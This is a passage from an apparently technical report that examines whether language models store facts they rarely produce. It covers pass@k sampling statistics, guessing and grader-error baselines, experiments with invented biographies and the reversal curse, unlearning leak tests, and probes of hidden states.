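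*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that, for large *k*, the shape of a pass@k curve depends on how many questions have success rates close to zero. If the number of questions with small rates follows a power law, the share still unsolved shrinks in proportion to 1/k^α, where α describes how crowded the region near zero is. With α at 1/2, for example, four times as many samples halve the unsolved share. This derivation does not depend on why the rates are small, so a curve that keeps rising as *k* grows does not establish that the model has many buried facts. A model that guesses, with ten plausible answers to some questions and ten thousand to others, could produce the same smooth curve as a model with many weak memories. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that pass@k also ignores how the model spreads its probability over the answers. Pass@k treats a correct answer that narrowly trails one rival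 the same as a correct answer competing with hundreds.

### Why "can produce" needs a threshold

It is tempting to say that a model "can produce" any answer that turns up in its samples. On its own this means almost nothing, because of how models turn scores into probabilities. A model gives every token *v* in its vocabulary a score *y(v)*, and the softmax function converts the scores:

P(v) = e^(y(v)/T) / (sum of e^(y(w)/T) over all tokens w)

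A language model computes token probabilities with exponentials, which are never zero, so every string of tokens has some probability. The model can therefore produce "Erlangen", "Timbuktu" or a page of gibberish. Saying that a model can produce an answer is informative only if the claim includes a number, such as a minimum probability or a maximum number of attempts. This is why Hayes and colleagues include both in their definition of extraction.

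Truncation methods, such as top-p and top-k sampling, make some strings impossible to produce. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, such as the 40 most probable, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If the first token of "Erlangen" ranks 41st, the word will never appear, however many samples are drawn.

*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, describes pass@k as testing whether a correct line of reasoning exists "anywhere within the model's output distribution". But it draws only eight samples, at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. Those settings exclude part of the distribution, and eight samples would miss even a line of reasoning with a 10% probability 43% of the time. Yang and colleagues can say more about low-probability outputs because they sampled at a temperature of 1 with no truncation.

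Temperature matters even without truncation. Suppose that "Erlangen" has a probability of 1/128 at *T* = 1, that "Göttingen" has all the rest, and that each is a single token. The expected counts are then:

| Temperature | Expected "Erlangen" answers in 128 |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 4.9 |
| 2.0 | 10.4 |

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 increases the count about eightyfold, even though the model itself is unchanged. A false answer with the same starting probability would increase just as much, so a higher count at a higher temperature is not evidence of memory. In a real model, thousands of other tokens also gain probability as the temperature rises, so the right answer eventually becomes less likely again.

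Rephrasing the question changes the scores. If a new wording raises the score of "Erlangen" by 2 relative to "Göttingen", the odds increase by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the expected count at *T* = 1 rises from 1 to 7. If a wording lowers the score by 2, the expected count falls to 0.14, and a researcher who used that wording would probably record the fact as absent.

Pooling samples from several wordings can hide such differences. Ten wordings that each succeed 1% of the time have the same pooled rate as nine that always fail and one that succeeds 10% of the time. The second pattern is arguably more interesting because it suggests that a particular cue elicits the answer. A count from a single prompt, like the one Yang and colleagues used, cannot show which pattern the model follows.

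### How often guessing would succeed

*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a very large *k* gives flawed reasoning more chances to "stumble onto a correct solution", so it stops at 32 samples. For factual questions, we can calculate this effect for a model that knows only what type of answer to give. If it guesses evenly among *m* options, its chance of at least one correct answer in 128 samples is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^128.

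| What the model knows about the answer | Options | Chance of at least one hit | Hits that guessing would reach less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a US state | 50 | 92% | 6 |
| It is a year in a known century | 100 | 72% | 4 |
| It is a country | 195 | 48% | 3 |
| It is a date in a known century | about 36,500 | 0.35% | 1 |
| It is a person's full name | 1,000,000 (assumed) | 0.01% | 1 |

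A model that names the right US state once in 128 tries has done worse than random guessing, which would be right about 2.6 times on average. Guessing is a poor explanation if the model names the right spouse once, because a model with no information about the couple would almost never produce the name. The exception is when the couple share a surname and the question includes it, so that the model only has to guess a first name. If one woman in fifty of that generation was called Anna, guessing "Anna" would be as likely to be right as guessing a state.

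Models also guess some answers more often than others. A model that guesses states in proportion to their population would say "California" about 12% of the time, or about 15 times in 128 samples, and "Wyoming" about 0.17% of the time. Fifteen correct answers are therefore no evidence of a stored fact if the answer is "California", but very strong evidence if it is "Wyoming". Guessing would produce even one "Wyoming" in 128 samples only 20% of the time. Because the guess rate depends on the particular answer as well as the type of question, a single cut-off for all questions gets both cases wrong.

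The strength of the evidence from one correct answer depends on how much more likely that result is if the model has stored the fact than if it is guessing. Suppose a model that has stored the fact produces it in 1% of samples. The probability of exactly one correct answer in 128 samples is then about 36%. For a model guessing among 200 equally likely towns, the probability is 34%, so the result favours memory over guessing by a factor of only 1.05 and is nearly worthless as evidence. If the chance of guessing correctly were one in a million, the factor would be about 2,800, and the same result would be close to decisive.

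Testing many questions also increases the number of guesses that may be mistaken for knowledge. Even if guessing passes the cut-off less than 5% of the time, up to 150 guessed facts could be counted as known in a test of 3,000 questions.

### Mistakes by the grader

A lenient grader has much the same effect as a lucky guesser. If it accepts each wrong answer with a probability of 1%, independently, a model that is wrong 128 times has a 72% chance of at least one false credit. Adding a small rate of correct answers makes the problem plainer. Let *f* be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and *m* the share of right answers that it rejects. The share it accepts overall is

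p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

With *p* at 1/128, *f* at 1% and *m* at 20%, the grader accepts about two answers in 128, and about 61% of the accepted answers are wrong. *More Bang for the Buck* extends its analysis to imperfect graders, provided that *f* + *m* is below 1. Under that condition, questions the model answers correctly more often still get more acceptances on average, but the condition does not make an individual acceptance trustworthy.

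Yang and colleagues found no false acceptances when they checked their grader, but human annotators had judged only 80 of the 200 answers to be wrong. By the same calculation as before, zero errors in 80 are compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to 3.7%. A grader with a rate of 1% would make no false acceptances in 80 wrong answers 45% of the time. The grader also rejected 11 of the 56 answers that annotators considered correct among those sampled before the models' RL training, so some counts of zero may be due to the grader rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form.

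A grader run without randomness gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same answer to the same question, so its errors are not independent. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of distinct wrong answers, and all 128 samples give the wrong answer "Göttingen". The chance of any false credit is 1%, compared with 72% if the errors were independent, but if the grader accepts the answer, the count is 128 out of 128. If the samples contain 20 different wrong answers, the chance that the grader accepts at least one is 18%, and the false count depends on how often the accepted answers appear. The average number of false credits is 1.28 in every case. Repeated errors therefore concentrate false credits in a few questions instead of scattering single ones over most of them, and the resulting counts are sometimes high enough to look like solid knowledge.

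More sampling cannot correct a repeated grading error. A person can find and correct it with little effort by reading each distinct answer that the grader accepted. A question with one or two hits has at most two such answers.

### How often current models guess

All of this assumes that a model guesses when it does not know the answer, and models differ greatly in how often they do. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how readily a model guesses, rather than how likely its guesses are to be right.

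In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave the rates for two Google models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, the same firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added two newer OpenAI models. The last column below illustrates how often a model that knows only that the answer is a US state would name the right one at least once in 128 samples, if it guessed at the listed rate and otherwise declined to answer.

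| Model | Share of non-correct responses that were wrong answers | Chance of a lucky state in 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 72% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 78% |

The published rates come from many questions, so a model with a rate of 50% might always guess on half of them and never on the others. Still, equally ignorant models could have very different pass@128 scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on an earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Guessing that much less often would produce fewer lucky correct answers even if the model's stored facts stayed the same.

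A model that declines to answer when it is unsure also withholds its weak but correct associations, so a count of zero may reflect its tendency to decline more than a lack of knowledge. The prompt that Yang and colleagues used asks for "a single entity, as concise as possible", which gives the model no explicit way to decline. The samples therefore include more of the model's low-probability answers, along with more guesses.

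### Separating a rare memory from a guess

The easiest way to control for lucky guesses is to choose questions with very many possible answers, such as exact dates or full names. One correct sample is then substantial evidence that the model knows the fact, provided that the question does not give part of the answer away. However, such questions may be unrepresentative, so we cannot use results for dates to estimate what share of the correct answers about countries were lucky.

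For smaller answer sets, researchers can compare the right answer with wrong answers of the same type that are about as common in general. If "Erlangen" appears once in 128 samples, and so do "Tübingen", "Marburg" and "Würzburg", the model is probably listing university towns. Making this comparison by sampling is slow, because distinguishing a rate of 1 in 128 from a rate of 1 in 400 takes about 3,000 samples per question. Calculating each town's probability from the token probabilities is faster. Hayes and colleagues tested such a calculation on 250 Wikipedia passages and found that it matched the results of drawing 1,000 samples per passage.

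The comparison works best over many questions. If a model is only guessing, the right town should rank first among 20 well-matched towns for about 5% of questions, or 50 in 1,000. Suppose it ranks first for 200. If a stored fact always puts the right town first, then about 158 of these questions involve something the model has learned about the person, and the other 42 are lucky guesses. This is good evidence that the model has stored facts of this kind, but it does not show which of the 200 questions involve them.

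Asking the question in several wordings guards against relying on a correct answer that depends on one odd prompt. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (2025) recommends checking for guessing by testing whether repeated answers are consistent. A model that picks at random among five choices has about one chance in ten million of being right all ten times, but an 89% chance of being right at least once, which is all that pass@10 requires.

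However, consistent answers can still be guesses. A model that favours "California" whenever it has to name a state will do so however the question is worded. So the right answer has to rank above its matched alternatives in each wording, and it should lose that advantage when the question is about someone else. If a model ranks Erlangen above Tübingen and Marburg for Noether, but not for Richard Dedekind or David Hilbert, it has probably learned something that links Noether to Erlangen. That link might still not be that she was born there, since she also took her doctorate in Erlangen and taught there for years. To find out, a researcher would have to compare these answers with the model's answers about where she studied and worked, or know exactly what its training data contained about her.

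## Evidence from facts planted or removed by training

Researchers can know exactly what a model's training data contains about a person they invented, which they rarely can for a real person such as Emmy Noether. If a model trained on an invented biography fails to answer a question about that person, the reason cannot be that the fact was missing from its training data. The chance of guessing correctly is also easy to calculate, because the experimenters drew the answers at random from lists of known length.

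### One biography or five

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A six-sentence biography of each person stated these facts in that order and gave the person's name only in the first sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small model of 124 million parameters on only these biographies, until it predicted the facts in them with over 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. Training had included the biographies of this second half hundreds of times, but no questions about them.

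The model answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It got 33% of the birth dates right, which cannot be luck, because there were 67,200 possible dates. It seems to have recalled almost nothing else. Always answering "New York" would get the city of work right 13.7% of the time, and random guessing would get each of the other facts right at most 1% of the time. The birth dates and guesses like these would together account for about 8 of the 9.7 percentage points.

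More varied biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers about held-out people |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five with different wordings, standard order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, each shuffled | 70% |
| Five with different wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

More training on a single biography did not help. A model more than five times as large, which was trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

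To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, to predict each person's employer at several points in the biography. With one biography per person, the probe was right about 2% of the time at earlier points, barely better than the 1.5% it would get by always choosing the most common answer. Just before the employer's name, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently tied the employer to the combination of details in the earlier sentences, such as birth date and university. With five shuffled wordings of each biography, the probe could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them, so the model had tied them to the person's name.

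The employer in a single biography is a stored fact in this report's sense, because the model produces it when given the preceding sentences. A question that contains only the name does not elicit it. Allen-Zhu and Li did not sample answers, so we do not know whether the right employer is at least in the low-probability tail. But if the name carries as little information about the employer as the probe suggests, the model is effectively picking at random among 263 employers, and 128 samples would include the right one about 39% of the time. That correct answer would be luck even though the model has stored the fact, so knowing that a fact is stored is not enough to conclude that a rare correct answer comes from it.

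### From small models to large ones

Experiments that train small models on invented facts can show that an effect is possible and isolate its cause. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a later study that adapts the same biographies, gives three reasons for using them. No fact in the biographies can be worked out from the others, so a model can't use reasoning in place of recall. The text is synthetic, so researchers can control exactly the content and variety of the training data. And earlier research suggests that small models trained on these biographies store and use facts much as large models do.

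These experiments cannot show how often a large model stores a fact that it cannot state. Text from the web repeats many facts in different words and orders. Even when a fact appears only once, the model may be better able to state it because of what it has read about other people. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the original people, who still had only one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding Wikipedia articles and books instead did not have this effect, so the extra text apparently has to resemble the biographies.

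Accuracy also depends on when the model sees the questions. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the initial training, rather than saving them for fine-tuning, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, with a single unshuffled biography per person. A large model's training text contains many questions and answers, which is another reason not to apply the 9.7% figure to large models.

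### Facts that work in one direction

Varied wording does not solve every problem. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 celebrities the name came first, and for another 30 the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. Facts about a third group appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

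The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results with greedy decoding:

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These results alone don't rule out that the correct name was in the tail, just below the wrong ones, so Berglund and colleagues also measured its probability. For each of the 30 name-first facts, they gave the model the description in ten new prompts and compared the average log-probability of the correct name with that of a random wrong name from the training data. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 runs. In 11 of them, the random name was slightly more probable on average.

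In one run of the largest model, the average log-probabilities were −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to typical probabilities of about 1 in 35,000 and 1 in 29,000. The correct name is in the tail of the model's distribution, but so is every other name. At that rate, 128 samples would include the correct name about 0.4% of the time, and a random name about as often.

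With only 30 facts per run, the test could have missed a modest effect. In one run, the two names differed in probability by a factor of about 2.7, which was not statistically significant. But even if the correct name were ten times as probable as measured, its probability would be only about 1 in 3,500. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for very simple models. It analyses single-layer transformers and argues that the probability of the reversed answer stays negligible throughout training.

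The model still has some usable link between the description and the name. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, repeated the experiment with six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and added a multiple-choice test. After name-first training, the models scored between 0.3% and 3.9% when they had to produce the name from the description, but 65% to 78% when they could choose it from four options (chance is 25%). When Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to recall a relevant fact before choosing, the recalled facts usually began with a name. The models seem to start from the names in the options and recall facts in the direction they were trained on.

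Facts learned with the description first showed the opposite pattern. The models scored 85% to 94% when they had to produce the name, but only 22% to 31% when they had to choose it. A model can therefore pass one test of a fact and fail another, depending on how its training text stated the fact. For name-first facts, sampling answers to the open question would be a poor way to find out what the model had stored, however many samples one took.

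The reversal curse also appears in newer models. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that Google's Gemma 3 4B had reverse accuracy near zero after standard training. Training that sometimes hid the name and made the model fill it in raised accuracy on the celebrity facts to 45%. When training never hid the name, accuracy fell to zero. Even in the successful models, the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, which suggests that the models had stored two separate entries. If so, a model that learned only "Daphne Barrington is the director" may lack the entry needed to answer the reverse question.

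It is less clear how much this matters for facts in ordinary training text. *RECALL* (2025) reports that repeated passages can help a model get from the end of a fact to its beginning. But Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, because most facts are rare. Berglund and colleagues found signs of the problem in GPT-4, which could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, when given the parent, named the celebrity at least once in ten samples for only 33% of pairs. This is weaker evidence than their results with invented celebrities, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

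### Sampling models that should have forgotten

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model stop stating certain facts, for example because they are private, while leaving its other abilities intact. Because the model certainly had these facts before unlearning, researchers can check whether they are still there afterward. Most tests of unlearning have relied on one greedy answer per question, which would miss facts that the model still produces, but only rarely.

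Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sampled answers from a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the model had forgotten everything they asked about, but sampling still produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the probability of a correct answer was above 10%. (This is a ceiling, not an observed rate, and it depends partly on the number of samples.)

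Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Leak@k*. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on all 200, then used various methods to make it forget 20 of them. For each of the 400 questions about those 20, they drew 200 samples at temperature 1 without truncation, and a second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. Their measure, leak@k, equals pass@k when answers are marked only as right or wrong.

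They also tested a model trained only on the other 180 authors. It had never seen the facts to be forgotten, so its score measures how often guesses and lenient marking produce apparent leaks. NPO and BLUR-NPO in the table are unlearning methods that lower the probability of the answers to be forgotten.

| Model | Greedy answer | One sample | At least one of 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all authors | 34.3% | 28.8% | 88.6% |
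| After NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| After BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| Never saw the 20 authors | 8.3% | 16.9% | 62.2% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that unlearned models still hold the facts and that sampling brings them out. NPO's rise from 19.0% with greedy decoding to 74.5% with 128 samples is weak support for this, because the model that never saw the facts rises nearly as much, from 8.3% to 62.2%. NPO's lead over that model suggests that NPO left some of the facts in place, but the lead is almost as large with greedy decoding (10.7 points) as with 128 samples (12.3 points). BLUR-NPO scores lower than the model that never saw the facts, so its 55.2% is no evidence, on average, that anything survived.

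The top and bottom rows are even more relevant to counting rare answers. With greedy decoding, the model that had learned the facts was right about four times as often as the one that had not, but with 128 samples it was right only 1.4 times as often. Taking more samples found more correct answers in both models but made it harder to tell which had learned the facts.

Many TOFU answers are easy to guess. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) counts it as a failure of unlearning when a model answers that one of the invented authors writes mainly in English, but a model never trained on facts about her might well give the same answer. Names are better evidence because they are harder to guess. One question in Reisizadeh and colleagues' test asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date. The NPO model produced the correct name, Moshe Ben-David, within 128 samples,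 while the answer they show from the model never trained on this author is "Amos Golan".

Answers can be easier to guess than they look. Another test used BBC news stories, including one about a Polish bus route to Hel that was changing its number from 666. A model whose training left out the stories to be forgotten still produced the new number, 669, in at least one of 64 samples. It may have picked a number close to 666.

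Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a method, RULE, which repeatedly samples the model during unlearning, collects the answers that leak and trains against them. Its best version had a leak rate on TOFU of 0.1% with one sample and 4.1% with 128. These rates are impressive for keeping the answers from appearing, but a model that had never seen the facts would produce them by chance far more often. RULE must therefore have trained the model to avoid the right answers, or to avoid the usual kinds of answer altogether. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that unlearning should be judged against a model retrained without the facts, and that researchers should compare internal states as well as outputs. By that standard, a leak rate far below the rate expected from guessing is also suspicious, because a model retrained without the facts would not avoid them.

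## Evidence from internal states

If a model rarely produces a fact, researchers can look for traces of it in the model's hidden states. For every token, each layer computes a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes it to the next layer. The last layer's hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token. Earlier hidden states may contain information that has no effect on those probabilities, or too little to change the answer.

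### How a probe works

To train a probe that recognises correct answers, researchers typically give the model many questions, each followed by a candidate answer, and record the hidden state *h* at the end of the answer. They label each answer right or wrong and fit a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression:

P(correct | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The classifier multiplies each number in *h* by a weight from the list *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability. Training changes only *w* and *b*, not the language model. If such a probe, trained without any questions about Emmy Noether, scores "Erlangen" above "Göttingen" as her birthplace, the information that favoured Erlangen may have come from the model.

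A probe's success may also come from its training examples. The probe learns whatever separates the right answers from the wrong ones in those examples, which could be how famous an answer is, how well it fits the type of question, or how cautiously it is worded. Much of the dispute over probes is about which of these they have learned.

Researchers often report a probe's success as an AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If the two answers belong to different questions, a probe can do well just by recognising hard questions, which is not evidence that the model knows where Noether was born. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates comparisons across questions from comparisons within the same question, in models that run the same layers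 several times. Early in the models' reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across questions that already accounted for difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Only comparisons within the same question bear on whether a model holds a particular fact.

### Early comparisons of probes and answers

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without telling it which answers were right. They turned yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", into pairs of texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Exactly one text in each pair is true, so the probe's probabilities for the two, p⁺ and p⁻, should add up to 1. Training minimised

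[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where the squared bracket penalises inconsistency and the other term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for any general bias toward one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most models answered about as well as before, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model did not fall. This is decent evidence that a prompt can change a model's answers without erasing the information behind them. It is less clear that the information is knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) objects that the method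 removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", finds the most prominent feature that still differs between the two texts, and assumes that this feature is truth. Other features, such as whether most people would believe the statement, also flip between "Yes" and "No" and would satisfy the training formula just as well.

Probes are often a few points more accurate than a model's answers, and some researchers took this to mean that models "lie". *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined individual disagreements between probes and answers in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In its example, a model asked "Is Sting a police officer?" gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, while the probe gives "yes" only a 0.1 chance of being correct. On two of three datasets, such confident contradictions were rare, and the model was right where the probe was wrong nearly as often as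 the reverse. Most disagreements arose because the model or the probe was unsure. Averaging their outputs did better than the probe alone in four of six tests, so the answers carried some information that the probe had missed.

A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, while the model has to answer without any. To make the comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs. Its answers then beat the probe by 6.9 points on science questions and by 4.0 on a set of true and false claims, but lost by 1.7 on general yes-no questions. Part of what looks like hidden knowledge may therefore be the benefit the probe gets from training on the test's format.

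Some of this knowledge can be read from the model's output scores without a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered "YES" to every question about logical validity and so was right exactly half the time. Yet the gap between its scores for "YES" and "NO" ranked valid arguments above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. The model's answers didn't reflect this difference because it had a fixed preference for "YES". Something similar could happen with Noether's birthplace if the model has a strong general preference for "Göttingen", and one could detect it from token probabilities alone, as Dong and colleagues' KaRR tries to do.

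Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, came closer to the case of a rare correct answer. They first showed that, in a long response, a probe works best when it reads at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, a probe at that position reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on token probabilities. They then drew 30 responses to each question at *T* = 1 and used the probe to choose one.

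Where the model usually answered correctly, the probe made little difference. In other groups accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some cases. One of these groups consisted of questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but the right one at least once, much like "Göttingen" and "Erlangen". (Another gave many different answers. The paper's label for it implies that none of the samples was right, but no choice could have succeeded then, so it must mean the neighbouring group, with at least one right answer.)

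The size of these gains is hard to interpret because the favourite answer to these questions is wrong by definition, so any method that avoids it will look good. If a question in this group had three distinct answers, for example, picking one at random would be right a third of the time. But a probe that only avoided favourites would have done badly on the questions that the model usually got right. This probe did not, so it evidently used some information about which answers were correct. That information was fairly specific to the task, since probes trained on one kind of task rarely beat token probabilities on another, although they did transfer between sets of factual questions.

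### Scoring every pair of answers

*Inside-Out* turned these hints into a definition. Gekhman and colleagues take all the plausible answers to a question, pair each correct one with each incorrect one, and apply a scoring method to them. Then

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K is 0.5 on average if the scores are random and 1 if every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. K* is stricter, since it is 1 when K is 1 and 0 otherwise. Correct answers can include several wordings of the same fact. The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used one wording per question.

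This definition can give a high score even when the model rarely produces the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is "Erlangen", and a model ranks "Göttingen" above it and fifty other towns below it. The model will nearly always answer wrongly, but K is 50/51, or about 0.98, while K* is 0.

A scoring method is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use the hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues tested three external methods: the probability of the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and "P(True)", the probability that the model would call a proposed answer correct when shown it. Their internal method was a probe. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

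The bus question, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", shows how this works. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
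| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. By plain probability, "Volvo" scores higher than "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", while "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none of the incorrect answers, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo" and lowers K to 2/8. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three incorrect answers and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" scores higher than two. Ties don't count, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so K* is 1 for the probe and 0 for the other methods.

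A perfect ranking can depend on a small difference in scores. The probe gives "Volvo" 0.080 and BMW Group 0.065, and a small change in either score would reduce K* to 0. The probe also gives every answer less than a 50% chance of being correct. The word "Volvo" appears in the question, which may have helped that answer rank first. The question stayed in the dataset because Gekhman and colleagues removed only questions that contained the full reference answer, here "Volvo Buses".

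### How much more the probe found

In the full experiment, Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 samples at *T* = 1 from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B for each of about 1,700 questions. For the 64% of questions where the samples did not include the reference answer, they added it by hand, because a correct answer counts toward K only if it is on the list.

The probe had a higher average K than any external method in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The gap averaged 40%, and was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. These are relative figures, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. P(True) was always the best external method, so when asked about an answer they were unlikely to produce, the models could often recognise it.

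The most striking result concerns answers that never appeared. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced a correct answer even once. Gekhman and colleagues describe these as facts that the model knows perfectly but practically cannot generate. When they also required the reference answer to have a calculated probability below 0.01, the figure was 7.2%. (It is not clear why this condition makes so much difference, since an answer with a probability of 0.01 would be missing from 1,000 samples only about four times in 100,000.)

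They then used the probe to choose answers, with these results:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Probe chooses among the samples | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Probe chooses, reference answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Oracle chooses among the samples | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

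The oracle is an imaginary judge that always picks a correct answer if there is one. Gemma, which had the largest gap in K, gained only one point from the probe. K rises whenever a correct answer moves above some wrong ones in the ranking, even if it doesn't reach the top, so a large gap in K doesn't necessarily mean many more right answers.

The difference between 23.7% and 44.3% in the table matters most for rare correct answers. For about a fifth of the questions, the model produced a correct answer at least once in 1,000 samples, but the probe chose a different one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have been guessing. They had chosen types of question that are hard to guess, but if a model names a particular record label once in 300 answers, whoever the musician is, that label will very probably appear in 1,000 samples. A probe that accurately detects knowledge would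 have no basis for ranking such a guess first. An inaccurate probe would produce the same gap, however, so the table doesn't show how many of these correct answers were lucky guesses.

### What else could put the right answer first

When the probe ranks an answer first, whether we can infer that the model knows it depends on what the probe learned. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding. For each question, they used the greedy answer as the right example and a wrong answer sampled at a temperature of 2 as the wrong one. They used only these questions because a probe trained on all questions might learn to detect whether the model knows the answer to a question at all, instead of comparing answers to it.

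However, this design allows other explanations for the probe's success. A greedy answer is usually more probable than one sampled at such a high temperature, so the probe could have learned to detect probability. The results suggest that it learned something more, because it ranked some answers first that the model almost never produces. High temperatures also yield odd and misspelled names, so the probe could have learned to prefer well-known, correctly spelled ones. And because the same record labels and manufacturers are the answers to many questions, it could have learned which ones are often right. That last explanation works poorly for questions about spouses, where nearly every answer is different, and the probe beat the external methods there too.

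These possibilities matter most for the reference answers added by hand. Each came from Wikidata, a public database, so it was a real name in its standard form, and it was the only candidate the model had not generated. The model generated the wrong candidates in 1,000 attempts, and they may have included invented people and garbled titles. A probe that gave higher scores to real, properly written names would often rank the reference answer first, even without any information about the question.

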